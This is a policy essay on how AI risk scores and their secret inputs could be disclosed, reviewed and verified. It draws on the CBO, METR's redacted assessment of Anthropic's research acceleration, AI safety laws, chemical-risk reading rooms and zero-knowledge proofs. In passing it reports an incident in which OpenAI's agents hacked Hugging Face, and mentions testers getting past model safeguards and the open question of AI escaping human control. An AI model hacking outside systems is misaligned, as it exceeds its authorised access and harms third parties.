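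One of its main criticisms was that the model treated terrorists' choices as random events with fixed probabilities, when real attackers look at the defences and adapt. Suppose attackers choose one method 80 percent of the time, with a 10 percent chance of success, and another 20 percent of the time, with an 8 percent chance. On average, 9.6 percent of attempts succeed. If the government blocks the first method completely, a model with fixed choices predicts that the success rate will fall to 1.6 percent. But if the attackers all switch to the second method, the rate falls only to 8 percent, so the model greatly overstates the benefit of blocking the first.

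This flaw is in the model's structure, so readers can understand it without knowing any of the 28 agents' scores. The committee could therefore explain it in a public report without revealing the classified results. The committee also urged the department to describe its mathematics and data sources fully enough for scientific peer review.

The SaferAI models have a related gap. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model in detail how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks, partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Anyone can read and dispute that choice, whereas the flaw in the bioterrorism assessment stayed in an official model until the department invited reviewers in.

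### What secrecy protects, and what it hides

The case for secrecy is that a scorer can publish a number later but can't take it back. Suppose publishing the details of the invented cyberattack made each AI-assisted attempt 10 percent more likely to succeed. Expected damage would rise from $300 million to $330 million a year. Defenders could offset this if the same details helped them cut the success rate by about 9 percent, which seems achievable for a common crime with many potential victims. For an attack that could kill a million people, even a small chance of the details helping an attacker is hard to justify, especially if experts with security clearances can do most of the checking.

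The case for openness is that the models contain mistakes, some of which are visible only in the details. In the SaferAI study, two kinds of attack appeared to become less risky with AI. Murray and colleagues traced this partly to the simulated experts' responses, which suggested that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The result was also partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some of the worst outcomes.

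Ignoring rare outcomes can change an average a lot. If a successful attack usually costs $1 billion but has a 10 percent chance of costing $11 billion, the average cost is $2 billion. An expert who considers only the usual case would halve the estimated risk, even if AI had no effect. Readers who saw only the total might conclude that AI had made the attack less dangerous.

Publishing the SaferAI models has already drawn useful criticism. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that much can be learned from benchmark scores about the real impact of a powerful new AI system. The researchers replied that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of their approach, and that some of their experts had found the assigned tasks irrelevant to the steps they had to estimate. The researchers plan to add more realistic tests and incident reports.

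Secrecy can also spare the scorer embarrassment. Murray and colleagues point out that if a published model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, that is strong evidence that the model needs review. A scorer that had kept the prediction secret could quietly change it. US rules forbid classifying information to conceal an error or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders who can't see the material can't tell whether officials have obeyed.

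The FRONTIER Act would address part of this problem. It would let developers remove material from the public version of a verifier's report to protect public safety, national security or their risk-prevention mechanisms, among other things, but they would have to describe the kind of material removed and explain why. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who have signed up to receive the reports, could ask the Commerce Department to review a deletion that seems too broad. Independent researchers could not request a review, although they may be the most likely to notice that a number is missing for a bad reason.

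### Can the structure be public when the numbers are not?

For most AI risks, the scorer could probably publish the model's general structure: the terms, how they combine, which ones it treats as independent, and what it leaves out. Critics could find important errors from the structure alone. For example, Murray and colleagues don't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although better odds would probably attract more of them. If the higher success rate in the invented example attracted 20 percent more groups, AI would add 0.08 successes a year instead of 0.05, or $160 million instead of $100 million.

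The scorer could also release its code with invented numbers in place of the real ones, like the test datasets that Matt Jensen proposed for budget models. Outsiders could then find programming mistakes, but they couldn't find errors in the real numbers, such as a 1 percent chance of success when the evidence supports 3 percent.

Publishing rough ranges instead of exact numbers would help a little. Suppose the scorer reveals the number of attempts and the uplift, but says only that the chance of success is between 0.3 and 3 percent and the damage is between $1 billion and $10 billion. The added damage could then be anywhere from $15 million to $1.5 billion a year. Readers could reject a wildly wrong total, but they couldn't check whether the risk exceeded a legal limit of, say, $200 million.

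Each year, the US Treasury publishes a detailed description of an imagined terrorist attack and asks insurers to estimate privately how much they would lose, according to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. An AI risk scorer could likewise publish a scenario in general terms, collect confidential estimates from several groups of experts, and report how far apart they were. If the estimates differed widely, the public would know not to trust the average, even without seeing the estimates for each step.

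How much the scorer publishes should depend on the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and Kryś, 2026) calls for tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of the same material. For common cybercrimes, the public tier could include most of the model, as SaferAI's publications already do. For biological attacks, it might contain only the general structure, the total and the range, because even a list of the steps could help an attacker.

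The scorer could move some material into the public tier as it ages. Murray and colleagues warn that cybercrime data more than a year old may no longer reflect current conditions. Old figures are therefore less useful to attackers, but anyone can still use them to check the scorer's record. Biological knowledge stays dangerous for much longer, so a fixed delay that suits cybercrime data could be dangerously short for pathogen data.

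## How much would AI developers let a scorer reveal?

AI developers would probably let a scorer publish its conclusions but hold back much of the evidence. The best test so far came in autumn 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Current AI safety laws require developers to publish summaries and tell regulators more, but they would not have prevented these redactions because they let developers keep trade secrets out of the public version.

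### What a scorer would need

A scorer would need at least six kinds of information that developers hold:

| Information | What the scorer would use it for | Main reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for unreleased models | Estimating uplift before release | Rivals would learn what is coming |
| Safeguard performance | Estimating how many attackers get through | Attackers could look for the weak points |
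| Misuse logs | Counting attackers and their attempts | The logs contain users' private conversations |
| Security details | Estimating the chance that someone steals a model | Thieves could use them |
| Internal use | Finding risks that arise before release | Rivals could copy how the company works |
| Research speed | Judging how soon an estimate will be out of date | The details could help rivals speed up |

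Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two general reasons for secrecy. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and the computing power the company uses.

A scorer can often leave out the sensitive part of a developer's data. For example, it could publish the number of blocked attempts in misuse logs without revealing what people typed. Research speed is harder to handle because critics need to know which methods caused a speed-up to judge whether it is real and will last. A rival gains little from hearing that a competitor's models are improving twice as fast, but could gain a lot from learning those methods.

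### What METR saw and found

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

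METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, training metrics, the compute used in each area of training, Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

The most transparent part of the analysis uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

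That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how hard the test tasks are, the ratio could be from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

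Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", which a program or another AI model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If the rate doubled, then without AI's help it would have been only about 1.2 times the old rate.

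The most dramatic figure METR collected came from informal Slack polls, where Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this figure little weight. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run, so personal speed is a poor guide to how fast the models improve.

### What Anthropic removed

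Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some of the redacted evidence was hard even to describe without revealing it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was one of the missing parts. METR had found no bottleneck holding back progress. This is among its most worrying findings, and readers have to take it largely on trust.

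Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

This reason is hard to assess because Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument both favor secrecy. If faster AI progress is dangerous, hiding the methods behind it protects the public, but it also protects the company's lead. Secrecy can also harm safety. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher, argues that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult.

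On 27 November the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the full assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing the same risk of speeding up rivals, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that this risk was a reason not to publish the material but didn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

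Byrne's distinction is sound, because letting a few committee members read a document would not speed up a rival unless someone leaked it. The CBO already handles tax returns this way.

### What readers can still check

Readers can see how much METR's benchmark estimate depends on its assumptions, and they can check the public part of the data. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could suggest a single jump in ability with no lasting change in the rate of improvement. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. An outsider who sees only the released models could therefore reach the wrong conclusion even if their calculations are correct.

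Outsiders have also challenged the claim that AI accounts for 80 percent of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a published formula in which progress depends on research labour, human or AI, and on the compute available for experiments:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling both labour and compute doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 percent. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. If companies do buy more, AI's own share of the speed-up falls below half.

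This is a useful criticism of a published number, much like questioning an assumed take-up rate in a budget score. It can't settle the matter, because the size of the increase in compute comes from an argument about incentives. Anthropic's records would show how much compute its experiments used, but the company treats such information as commercially sensitive.

METR published fuller evidence in its report on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as its authors. But outsiders could not replicate the analysis, because METR described its method without publishing its code or the instructions it gave to AI models.

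### When the public version differs from the private one

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

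In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration. A factor of 1.97 is literally less than 2, so readers of the public report could not have found an error in it. METR could object only because it had seen how close the figure was to 2.

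An earlier review shows that access also helps reviewers catch simpler mistakes. METR (2026) found that Anthropic, in its February 2026 risk report, had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but, based on other evidence, accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low.

The February report contained no redactions for METR to assess, but METR noted in its updated review that the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, which Anthropic only summarized. Counting redactions would be a poor way to measure a developer's openness, because a developer can leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything.

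### What the law requires

No law required Anthropic to commission the October assessment, so the company's agreement with METR governed the redactions. California, New York and the European Union do regulate the safety documents that developers must write themselves.

| Law | What the public gets | What the regulator gets | What developers may leave out in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for new models | Summaries of the risk from internal use, and incident reports | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
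| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar documents | Similar information, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Similar material |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full frameworks and model reports, with more on request | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

California and New York place their fullest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under California's law, developers must describe what they redact and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years, but they don't have to release it afterwards. The law also exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives summaries, so its officials may not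 be much more able than the public to recalculate a developer's estimate.

The EU's regulator can see much more. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice give the EU's AI Office unredacted reports, and those that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the act. The act also lets the European Commission demand further documents and evaluate a model directly, including through its source code. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Its officials must protect trade secrets, so its access doesn't give the public a right to the same material.

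None of the three laws sets a standard measure of research speed. A developer could comply with all of them without publishing a figure like METR's, let alone the evidence for one.

### Working back to a developer's secret

A scorer's published totals could also reveal how capable an unreleased system is. The invented cyberattack described earlier causes $200 million of damage a year without AI. Suppose the scorer's public model gives the best released AI system an uplift of 1.5, and adds 0.02 for every point by which an unreleased system beats it on a capability index. The scorer then announces that one developer's unreleased system would add $140 million a year.

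Since $140 million is 70 percent of $200 million, the uplift must be 1.7. That is 0.2 above the released system's uplift, so the secret system must be 10 points ahead. A rival now knows how much it has to catch up, even though the scorer never published a test result.

The scorer could round the figure to the nearest $100 million. Readers would then know only that the lead is between zero and about 12 points. But the best released system also adds $100 million, so rounding would hide that the new one is more dangerous, which is the main thing readers need to know.

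Combining several developers' figures would protect their confidentiality less than it protects taxpayers'. METR (2025) planned for its research to inform governments' tracking of risk as well as companies' own risk management. A scorer might try to do this by publishing only an industry-wide average, but a developer could sometimes use the average to work out a rival's figure. Suppose three developers have secret systems that are 10, 8 and 6 points ahead, so the published average is 8. The developer with the 10-point lead can calculate that the other two leads add up to 14. If one rival then releases its system and everyone sees that it is 6 points ahead, the developer can tell that the other rival's lead is 8.

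California will run into this problem with the anonymous, aggregated summary of safety incidents that it must produce each year from 2027. If the state reports two incidents in a year, a company that had one of them will know that a competitor had the other.

### Access by consent

The CBO gets most of its restricted data from federal agencies, under laws that entitle it to the data, and those agencies usually have little to lose from a score. Even drug makers can't respond to an unwelcome estimate by withholding their rebate data, because the CBO gets those data from the agency that runs Medicare. An AI developer would be supplying information about itself, and if its cooperation was voluntary, it could refuse the next request after the scorer published too much or reached a conclusion that hurt sales.

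A scorer that feared this might soften its findings without anyone asking it to. Developers could also choose lenient evaluators. Cotra thinks publishing evidence helps protect against this, because outside scientists can then judge how good an evaluator is.

Anthropic's record so far is better than this argument implies. METR published its criticism of the February report in May, and Anthropic still gave METR extensive data in August. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

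But Anthropic was an unusually willing subject. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development in September and named METR as a suitable evaluator, and the company broadly agreed with the assessment's conclusions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also supported the idea of independent evaluators with employee-like access. A better test of voluntary access would be whether a developer that disputed a damaging finding still let the evaluator publish the evidence for it.

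### The case for compulsory access

A scorer that compares developers needs the same information from all of them. If three out of four cooperate, the fourth may be the most dangerous, and the public might take its absence from the scores as a sign that it is safe. Compulsory access would solve this problem. It would also let the scorer publish findings that developers dislike without risking its access to their data.

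Some politicians and commentators already want more than voluntary cooperation. After the Hugging Face incident, the House of Commons science committee (2026) asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could obtain existing evidence once, but a scorer would need new data for every update.

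Security is a serious objection, because a body that held every leading developer's secrets would be a very attractive target. Even METR, a careful evaluator, has had near-misses. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public AI models from it in March and used up its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case. The scorer could reduce the danger by working on the developers' own computers, as METR's team at Anthropic does, and taking away only its results.

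Evidence that companies are forced to provide may also be less useful than evidence they share willingly. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it needed researchers to explain what the evidence meant. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Employees might be less frank with a lawyer beside them, and a company might stop writing down forecasts that a scorer could demand. The CBO has a similar worry about officials who advise it informally.

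A more basic difficulty, according to Cotra, is that much of the necessary evidence doesn't exist yet. Researchers have no settled way to test whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify. So besides giving the scorer a right to see documents, the law would have to let it require new tests, and the scorer would need staff who could design them.

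A legal right to data doesn't guarantee prompt access, as the CBO's long waits for some data agreements show. A law on AI scoring would need deadlines and penalties for missing them.

Developers would probably object most strongly to publication. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that if the Environmental Protection Agency disclosed a pesticide maker's trade secrets after the government had promised to keep them secret, that could amount to taking the company's property. The company had no such claim over data it submitted after Congress had made clear that the agency could disclose them. Congress could therefore strengthen an AI scorer's position by deciding what the scorer may publish before any data are collected, and by giving someone other than the developer the final decision on redactions.

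## How could outsiders check a score they cannot rerun?

Outsiders can check much of a score without seeing its secret inputs. Someone with access can rerun the calculation for them, and cryptography can show that nobody altered it afterwards. Neither method shows that the evidence and assumptions are sound, so the public has to rely on reviewers who have seen the evidence, or wait and compare predictions with events.

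### An audit or an ombudsman

At the November 2025 hearing, Arrington said that in 50 years the CBO had never had an audit except of its finances. Swagel supported one, but said some of the agency's work would need "the right group to assess what we're doing", according to the House Budget Committee. Congress could easily find people to audit the CBO's growth and inflation forecasts, because many economists make such forecasts, but far fewer people know the scoring rules that the CBO has to follow.

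The most useful audit would give outside experts the same access to restricted data that CBO staff have. They would choose past scores, rerun them, question the assumptions and publish their findings. Suppose they picked 30 of the 779 cost estimates from 2025 at random. If a tenth of all the estimates had serious errors, the auditors would have only about a 4 percent chance of missing them all. If one in a hundred did, that chance would be nearly three-quarters. They should therefore check the estimate for every very large bill and sample only the rest. Such an audit would probably take months, and its findings would start to go out of date as soon as analysts changed a model.

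Rauh and his colleagues call an audit a good start but want Congress to appoint a permanent ombudsman for the CBO and the JCT. The ombudsman would help the agencies release code and certify that they withheld only legally protected data. It would also report to Congress on what was blocking further releases, and pass on concerns about the models. Later, it could check whether scores the agencies rated "high confidence" deserved the label.

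The public could then complain to someone with full access, but an office that helps prepare releases would be certifying some of its own work. The score could also still be wrong, because the office would certify only that the secrecy was lawful.

An ombudsman for an AI risk scorer would have a harder job, because a statute determines whether a tax return is confidential, while deciding whether a success rate would help an attacker takes scientific judgement. The office would need its own experts in biology and computer security. It could then hear appeals from independent researchers, who could not request a review of redactions under the FRONTIER Act.

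### Certification by a third party

A French nonprofit called cascad reruns research for people who can't get the data themselves. The researcher sends cascad the article, the code, and a list of the datasets and software versions. CASD, a secure centre that holds confidential French government data, puts the code and data on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer environment. A cascad reviewer accredited by France's statistical secrecy committee can use the machine only during the check.

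The reviewer rebuilds the author's software set-up, runs the code, and compares every number and chart with the article. The public sees a certificate and usually the code, but never the data. In *Reproducibility Certification*, CASD promises a result within four weeks. cascad charges €500 per certificate, and CASD adds €2,000 for the secure environment from a project's second certificate onward. At €2,500 each, certifying 100 budget scores a year would cost €250,000, although a large simulation would take far more work than a typical article.

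In 2021 cascad reran the code of 168 research teams that had all analysed the same 720 million financial transactions, and reproduced their results exactly only 52 percent of the time, according to *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* (Pérignon, 2024). Pérignon, who co-founded cascad, says the slowest part of such a check, apart from getting restricted data, is rebuilding the author's software set-up.

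One certifier can serve many clients. Pérignon cites a count of 134 articles using CASD's data, published in 91 journals. Without cascad, each journal would have had to complete a long accreditation process to check its articles. He also cites an estimate that a single team working for 12 leading economics journals would cut the average cost of a check from $763 to $330. A certifier with clearance to use tax returns could check both the CBO and the JCT.

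Four weeks is too long to wait for a certificate when a bill is about to get a vote. The House passed its version of the 2025 reconciliation act two days after the CBO's partial estimate. But a certifier could check the standard models in advance, which would leave only the inputs for the new bill unverified. An AI risk scorer that published twice a year could wait for the certificate.

A certifier checks the calculation and leaves others to judge its merits. For a risk model like SaferAI's, the certifier could rerun the simulation that combines the experts' answers, but not the workshop where they gave them.

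Certifiers also can't get all the data. Vilhuber (2026), in *TRACE*, reports that the American Economic Association's data editor assessed 384 papers in 2025, and 62 percent of them used restricted data. The association's team got access to the data for 45 percent of those, so it lacked the restricted data for about a third of all the papers.

The TRACE system documents the original run so that nobody has to repeat it. The institution that holds the data records which files went in and came out, what software ran and when, and whether the program was cut off from the internet. It then signs the record digitally, which shows who issued it and that nobody has changed it since. Vilhuber points out that ordinary certificates often omit such details, including whether the authors helped or the checker changed the code. A working version, SIVACOR, is already in use.

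A scorekeeper could issue such a record on the day of the score. The record would be more credible if another body signed it, such as the agency that supplied the data, because a scorekeeper has an interest in its own result. Even then, the signature would show only that the signer followed its stated process, and the analysis could still be wrong or the package incomplete.

### Reading rooms for dangerous information

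The United States has a long-running system of tiered access to risk estimates for chemical accidents. Plants that handle certain dangerous chemicals must work out how far a toxic cloud or fire could spread, including in the worst case, and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Neighbours and fire departments need this information, but a saboteur could use it to choose a target. eCFR's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000) sets out who may see what:

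| Who | What they can see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone online | Technical details, such as the statistical model, wind speed and safety systems | None |
| Anyone who enters an address | Whether an accident might affect that address | None |
| Visitors to a reading room | Full scenarios for ten plants a month anywhere in the country, and for all plants that could affect their area | Photo ID, or proof of where they live or work |
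| Approved researchers | Full scenarios, with the plants' names | No passing them on to the public |
| Government officials | Electronic copies | Official use only |

The law requires at least 50 reading rooms. Visitors can take notes but can't photocopy anything, and some rooms need several days' notice to print the documents, according to EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*.

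These rules are mainly meant to stop people from collecting the scenarios in bulk. Local officials may tell the public the results for a plant, as long as they don't reproduce the format of the original report. But officials and approved researchers can face criminal penalties if they publish the reports without permission, or if they publish a state or national ranking of plants based on them. At the limit of ten plants a month, one visitor would need more than eight years to copy the scenarios for 1,000 plants. Ten visitors could do it in ten months, so the limit would slow a determined group but not stop it.

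An AI risk scorer could use a reading room for long documents, such as its full model of a common cybercrime or the evidence behind a developer's safety claims. Researchers could look for mistakes and publish their criticism after a check for hazardous details. A reading room would protect short secrets badly, because a visitor could easily remember, for example, that the hardest step in an attack succeeds 20 percent of the time.

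Governments can also reduce public access later. EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* listed the agency's online data tool as offline in July 2026 while the agency considered changes to it. EPA has also proposed rescinding most of an earlier rule's provisions for disclosing information about chemical risks to the public. An AI risk scorer's access rules would be more secure if Congress wrote them into law.

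### Cleared reviewers who can disagree in public

For the most dangerous inputs, a scorer could show everything to a few outside experts with security clearances and let them publish their verdict. Anthropic let METR do part of this by allowing it to disclose whether a finding depended heavily on redacted evidence. Reviewers of a risk score should also be free to publish a different score.

Suppose the scorer estimates that an AI system adds $100 million a year to the expected damage from the invented cyberattack. Three of five reviewers agree. The other two write that the figure should be at least $300 million, because the scorer has underestimated uplift. The public now knows how large the dispute is and that it concerns uplift, and Congress can ask for a closer look. A full review would probably take weeks or months, but the reviewers could follow the work from the start and publish their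 reviews with the score.

Readers still couldn't tell which side was right. The scorer might also choose friendly reviewers, or find a reason to withdraw a critic's clearance. Someone other than the scorer should appoint the reviewers for fixed terms. The scorer should be able to delete hazardous details from a dissent, but not the number it gives. Even a brief dissent can help an attacker if it reveals that a system's safeguards are weak.

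### A public sensitivity table

A scorer can let everyone test its conclusion without giving anyone access. It runs the secret model with several values for the most disputed inputs and publishes the results. The invented cyberattack causes $200 million of damage a year without AI, when 50 criminal groups are active. The table below shows how much AI would add at different levels of uplift, and what happens if AI also draws in 25 more groups:

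| Uplift | Added damage a year, 50 groups | Added damage a year, 75 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $20 million | $130 million |
| 1.5 | $100 million | $250 million |
| 2 | $200 million | $400 million |
| 3 | $400 million | $700 million |

If the law set a limit of $200 million, readers would know the system exceeds it when uplift is above 2, or above about 1.3 if the extra groups join in. They could compare those thresholds with published experiments on uplift. They could also see that new attackers may matter more than a small increase in each attacker's success. The table reveals no success rate for any step, no group's name and no target's losses.

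It does reveal some totals. An uplift of 1.1 adds a tenth to the damage, and since that tenth is $20 million, the damage without AI must be $200 million. If the scorer also announces an official estimate of $100 million with 50 groups, readers can work out that it used an uplift of 1.5. Those two numbers are probably harmless, but a table with a row for each safeguard might not be. Before publishing a table, the scorer should check what readers could learn by combining it with everything already released.

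The table takes little time to produce once the model works. Its main weakness is that every cell depends on the same hidden inputs. If 3 percent of attacks succeed without AI, rather than the 1 percent the scorer assumed, every figure should be three times as high, but readers couldn't tell that from the table. The scorer also chooses which uplift values to include, so a table that stopped at 1.5 would make the system look safe to anyone who didn't ask what happens at 3.

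### Two teams with the same evidence

A scorer could give the same secret evidence to two teams that don't talk to each other and publish both estimates. Similarly, the 168 teams whose code cascad reran each answered the same six questions from the same data. Two or three teams would be more realistic for secret evidence.

Suppose one team estimates that an AI system adds $80 million a year and the other estimates $240 million. They had the same evidence, so the threefold gap must come from their methods and judgement, or from a mistake. The teams could compare their work, publish which assumption explains most of the gap, and say whether either had changed its mind. The public should see the first estimates as well as the revised ones, because people's estimates often get closer after a discussion.

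The teams can work at the same time, so the score need not take much longer, apart from the comparison at the end. But using two teams costs roughly twice as much, and more people learn the secrets. Most of the experts SaferAI's researchers approached didn't take part, so a scorer might also struggle to fill two teams. It could use AI agents for the second team, but if both teams relied on the same AI model, they might make the same mistakes.

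The teams could agree closely and still both be wrong, because they use the same police records. If those records miss half of all attempted attacks, both teams could estimate the damage at half its true level. The scorer could reduce this problem by letting each team collect some of its own evidence.

### What cryptography can prove

A commitment is the simplest cryptographic check. The scorer runs its model file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. If the scorer later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor can run the same formula in seconds. Changing even one digit in the file would produce a different string, so a match proves the scorer hasn't altered the model since publishing the string.

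If a scorer commits to a drug rebate in whole percentages, anyone could hash all 101 possible values and see which one matches the commitment. To prevent this, the scorer has to add a long random number to the file before hashing it, and keep that number secret until the check. It must also publish only one commitment for each score, or it could commit to ten versions of a model and later reveal the one that turned out best.

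A stronger method is a zero-knowledge proof, a file that lets readers verify that a calculation on secret numbers produced the stated result, without revealing the numbers. A scorekeeper could commit to its confidential data, publish its code, and prove that the code turns those data into the official score. But the proof wouldn't protect the rebate on the invented drug, because readers could still work it out from the code and the score. For such models, the scorekeeper would also have to keep part of the code secret, and readers could verify only that it had run the program it committed to.

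Secure computation is useful when several parties hold the secrets. Suppose three AI developers want to publish their total number of security incidents without revealing their own counts. The first had 12 incidents. It splits that count into three random-looking numbers that add up to 12, such as 40, −63 and 35, then keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The others do the same with their counts. Each developer then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to their combined total, and nobody has seen anyone else's count. The method hides only the inputs, so two developers who pooled their counts could still work out the third's from the total. More complex versions can catch a participant who doesn't follow the procedure.

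Researchers have applied zero-knowledge proofs to AI models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a system in which a developer publishes a commitment to its model and sends each answer with a proof that this model produced it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a method that would suit a risk scorer better. The developer commits to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and proves to an auditor that the model reaches a claimed result on a public set of test texts. The auditor learns nothing else about the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that the computation needed for this kind of proof doesn't depend on how long the training took, and that the auditor can choose the test inputs. If the auditor chooses them after the commitment, the developer can't tune the model to the test.

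The main obstacle is how much time and computing power the proofs take. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, explain that general-purpose proof methods are too inefficient for today's large models, while faster methods work only for particular types of model. To address this, they built a system that merges many small proofs into one. But *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed ways to monitor AI systems in use, found that proofs for the largest models were still far too slow and computationally demanding for commercial use. None of the four vendors it examined offered them.

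A risk score needs much less calculation than a large language model does. Multiplying ten quantities together in a million simulated runs takes about ten million multiplications, while a language model with 100 billion weights can need 100 billion to produce one word. A scorer could therefore probably prove that its own arithmetic was correct long before developers can routinely prove what their largest models do. Someone else would have to help choose the simulation's random numbers, because otherwise the scorer could try many sets and keep the one with the most convenient result.

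None of these tools shows that the data or assumptions are right. If an input is wrong, the proof confirms only that the estimate was calculated correctly from it. A developer could also prove a true but misleading test result, for example by testing a model without the extra tools that a skilled attacker would give it.

### Track records for things that almost never happen

Outsiders can check the CBO's forecasts without rerunning them by comparing them with the actual revenue, spending and deficit figures published each year. A scorer of rare catastrophes has almost no outcomes to compare its estimates with.

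Suppose one scorer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 0.1 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 percent if the first scorer is right and about 99 percent if the second is. Ten years without a catastrophe would barely favour the lower estimate. It would take about 250 such years, with the risk unchanged throughout, before the evidence favoured the lower estimate by ten to one.

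The scorer could instead make predictions about more common events that its model depends on. For cybercrime, it could predict how many ransomware attacks insurers will report next year. For an AI system, it could predict how the next version will do on a benchmark, or whether outside testers will get past its safeguards within 30 days. It could also predict how often volunteers using AI will complete one harmless step of a simulated attack. Many of these results would arrive within months.

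The Brier score is a simple way to grade such predictions. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. If the scorer gives testers an 80 percent chance of getting past the safeguards and they succeed, the prediction scores 0.04. If they fail, it scores 0.64. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 percent earns 0.25. Suppose the scorer makes 100 predictions at 80 percent. If 80 of the events happen, its average is 0.16, which is better than always saying 50 percent. If only 50 happen, its average is 0.34, and the public has good reason to doubt its other numbers.

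Some of these predictions, such as which safeguard will fail first, would be dangerous to publish in advance. For those, the scorer could publish a commitment to the prediction and reveal the prediction itself once the developer has fixed the weakness. Someone outside the scorer should choose most of the questions, so that the scorer can't build a good record on easy ones.

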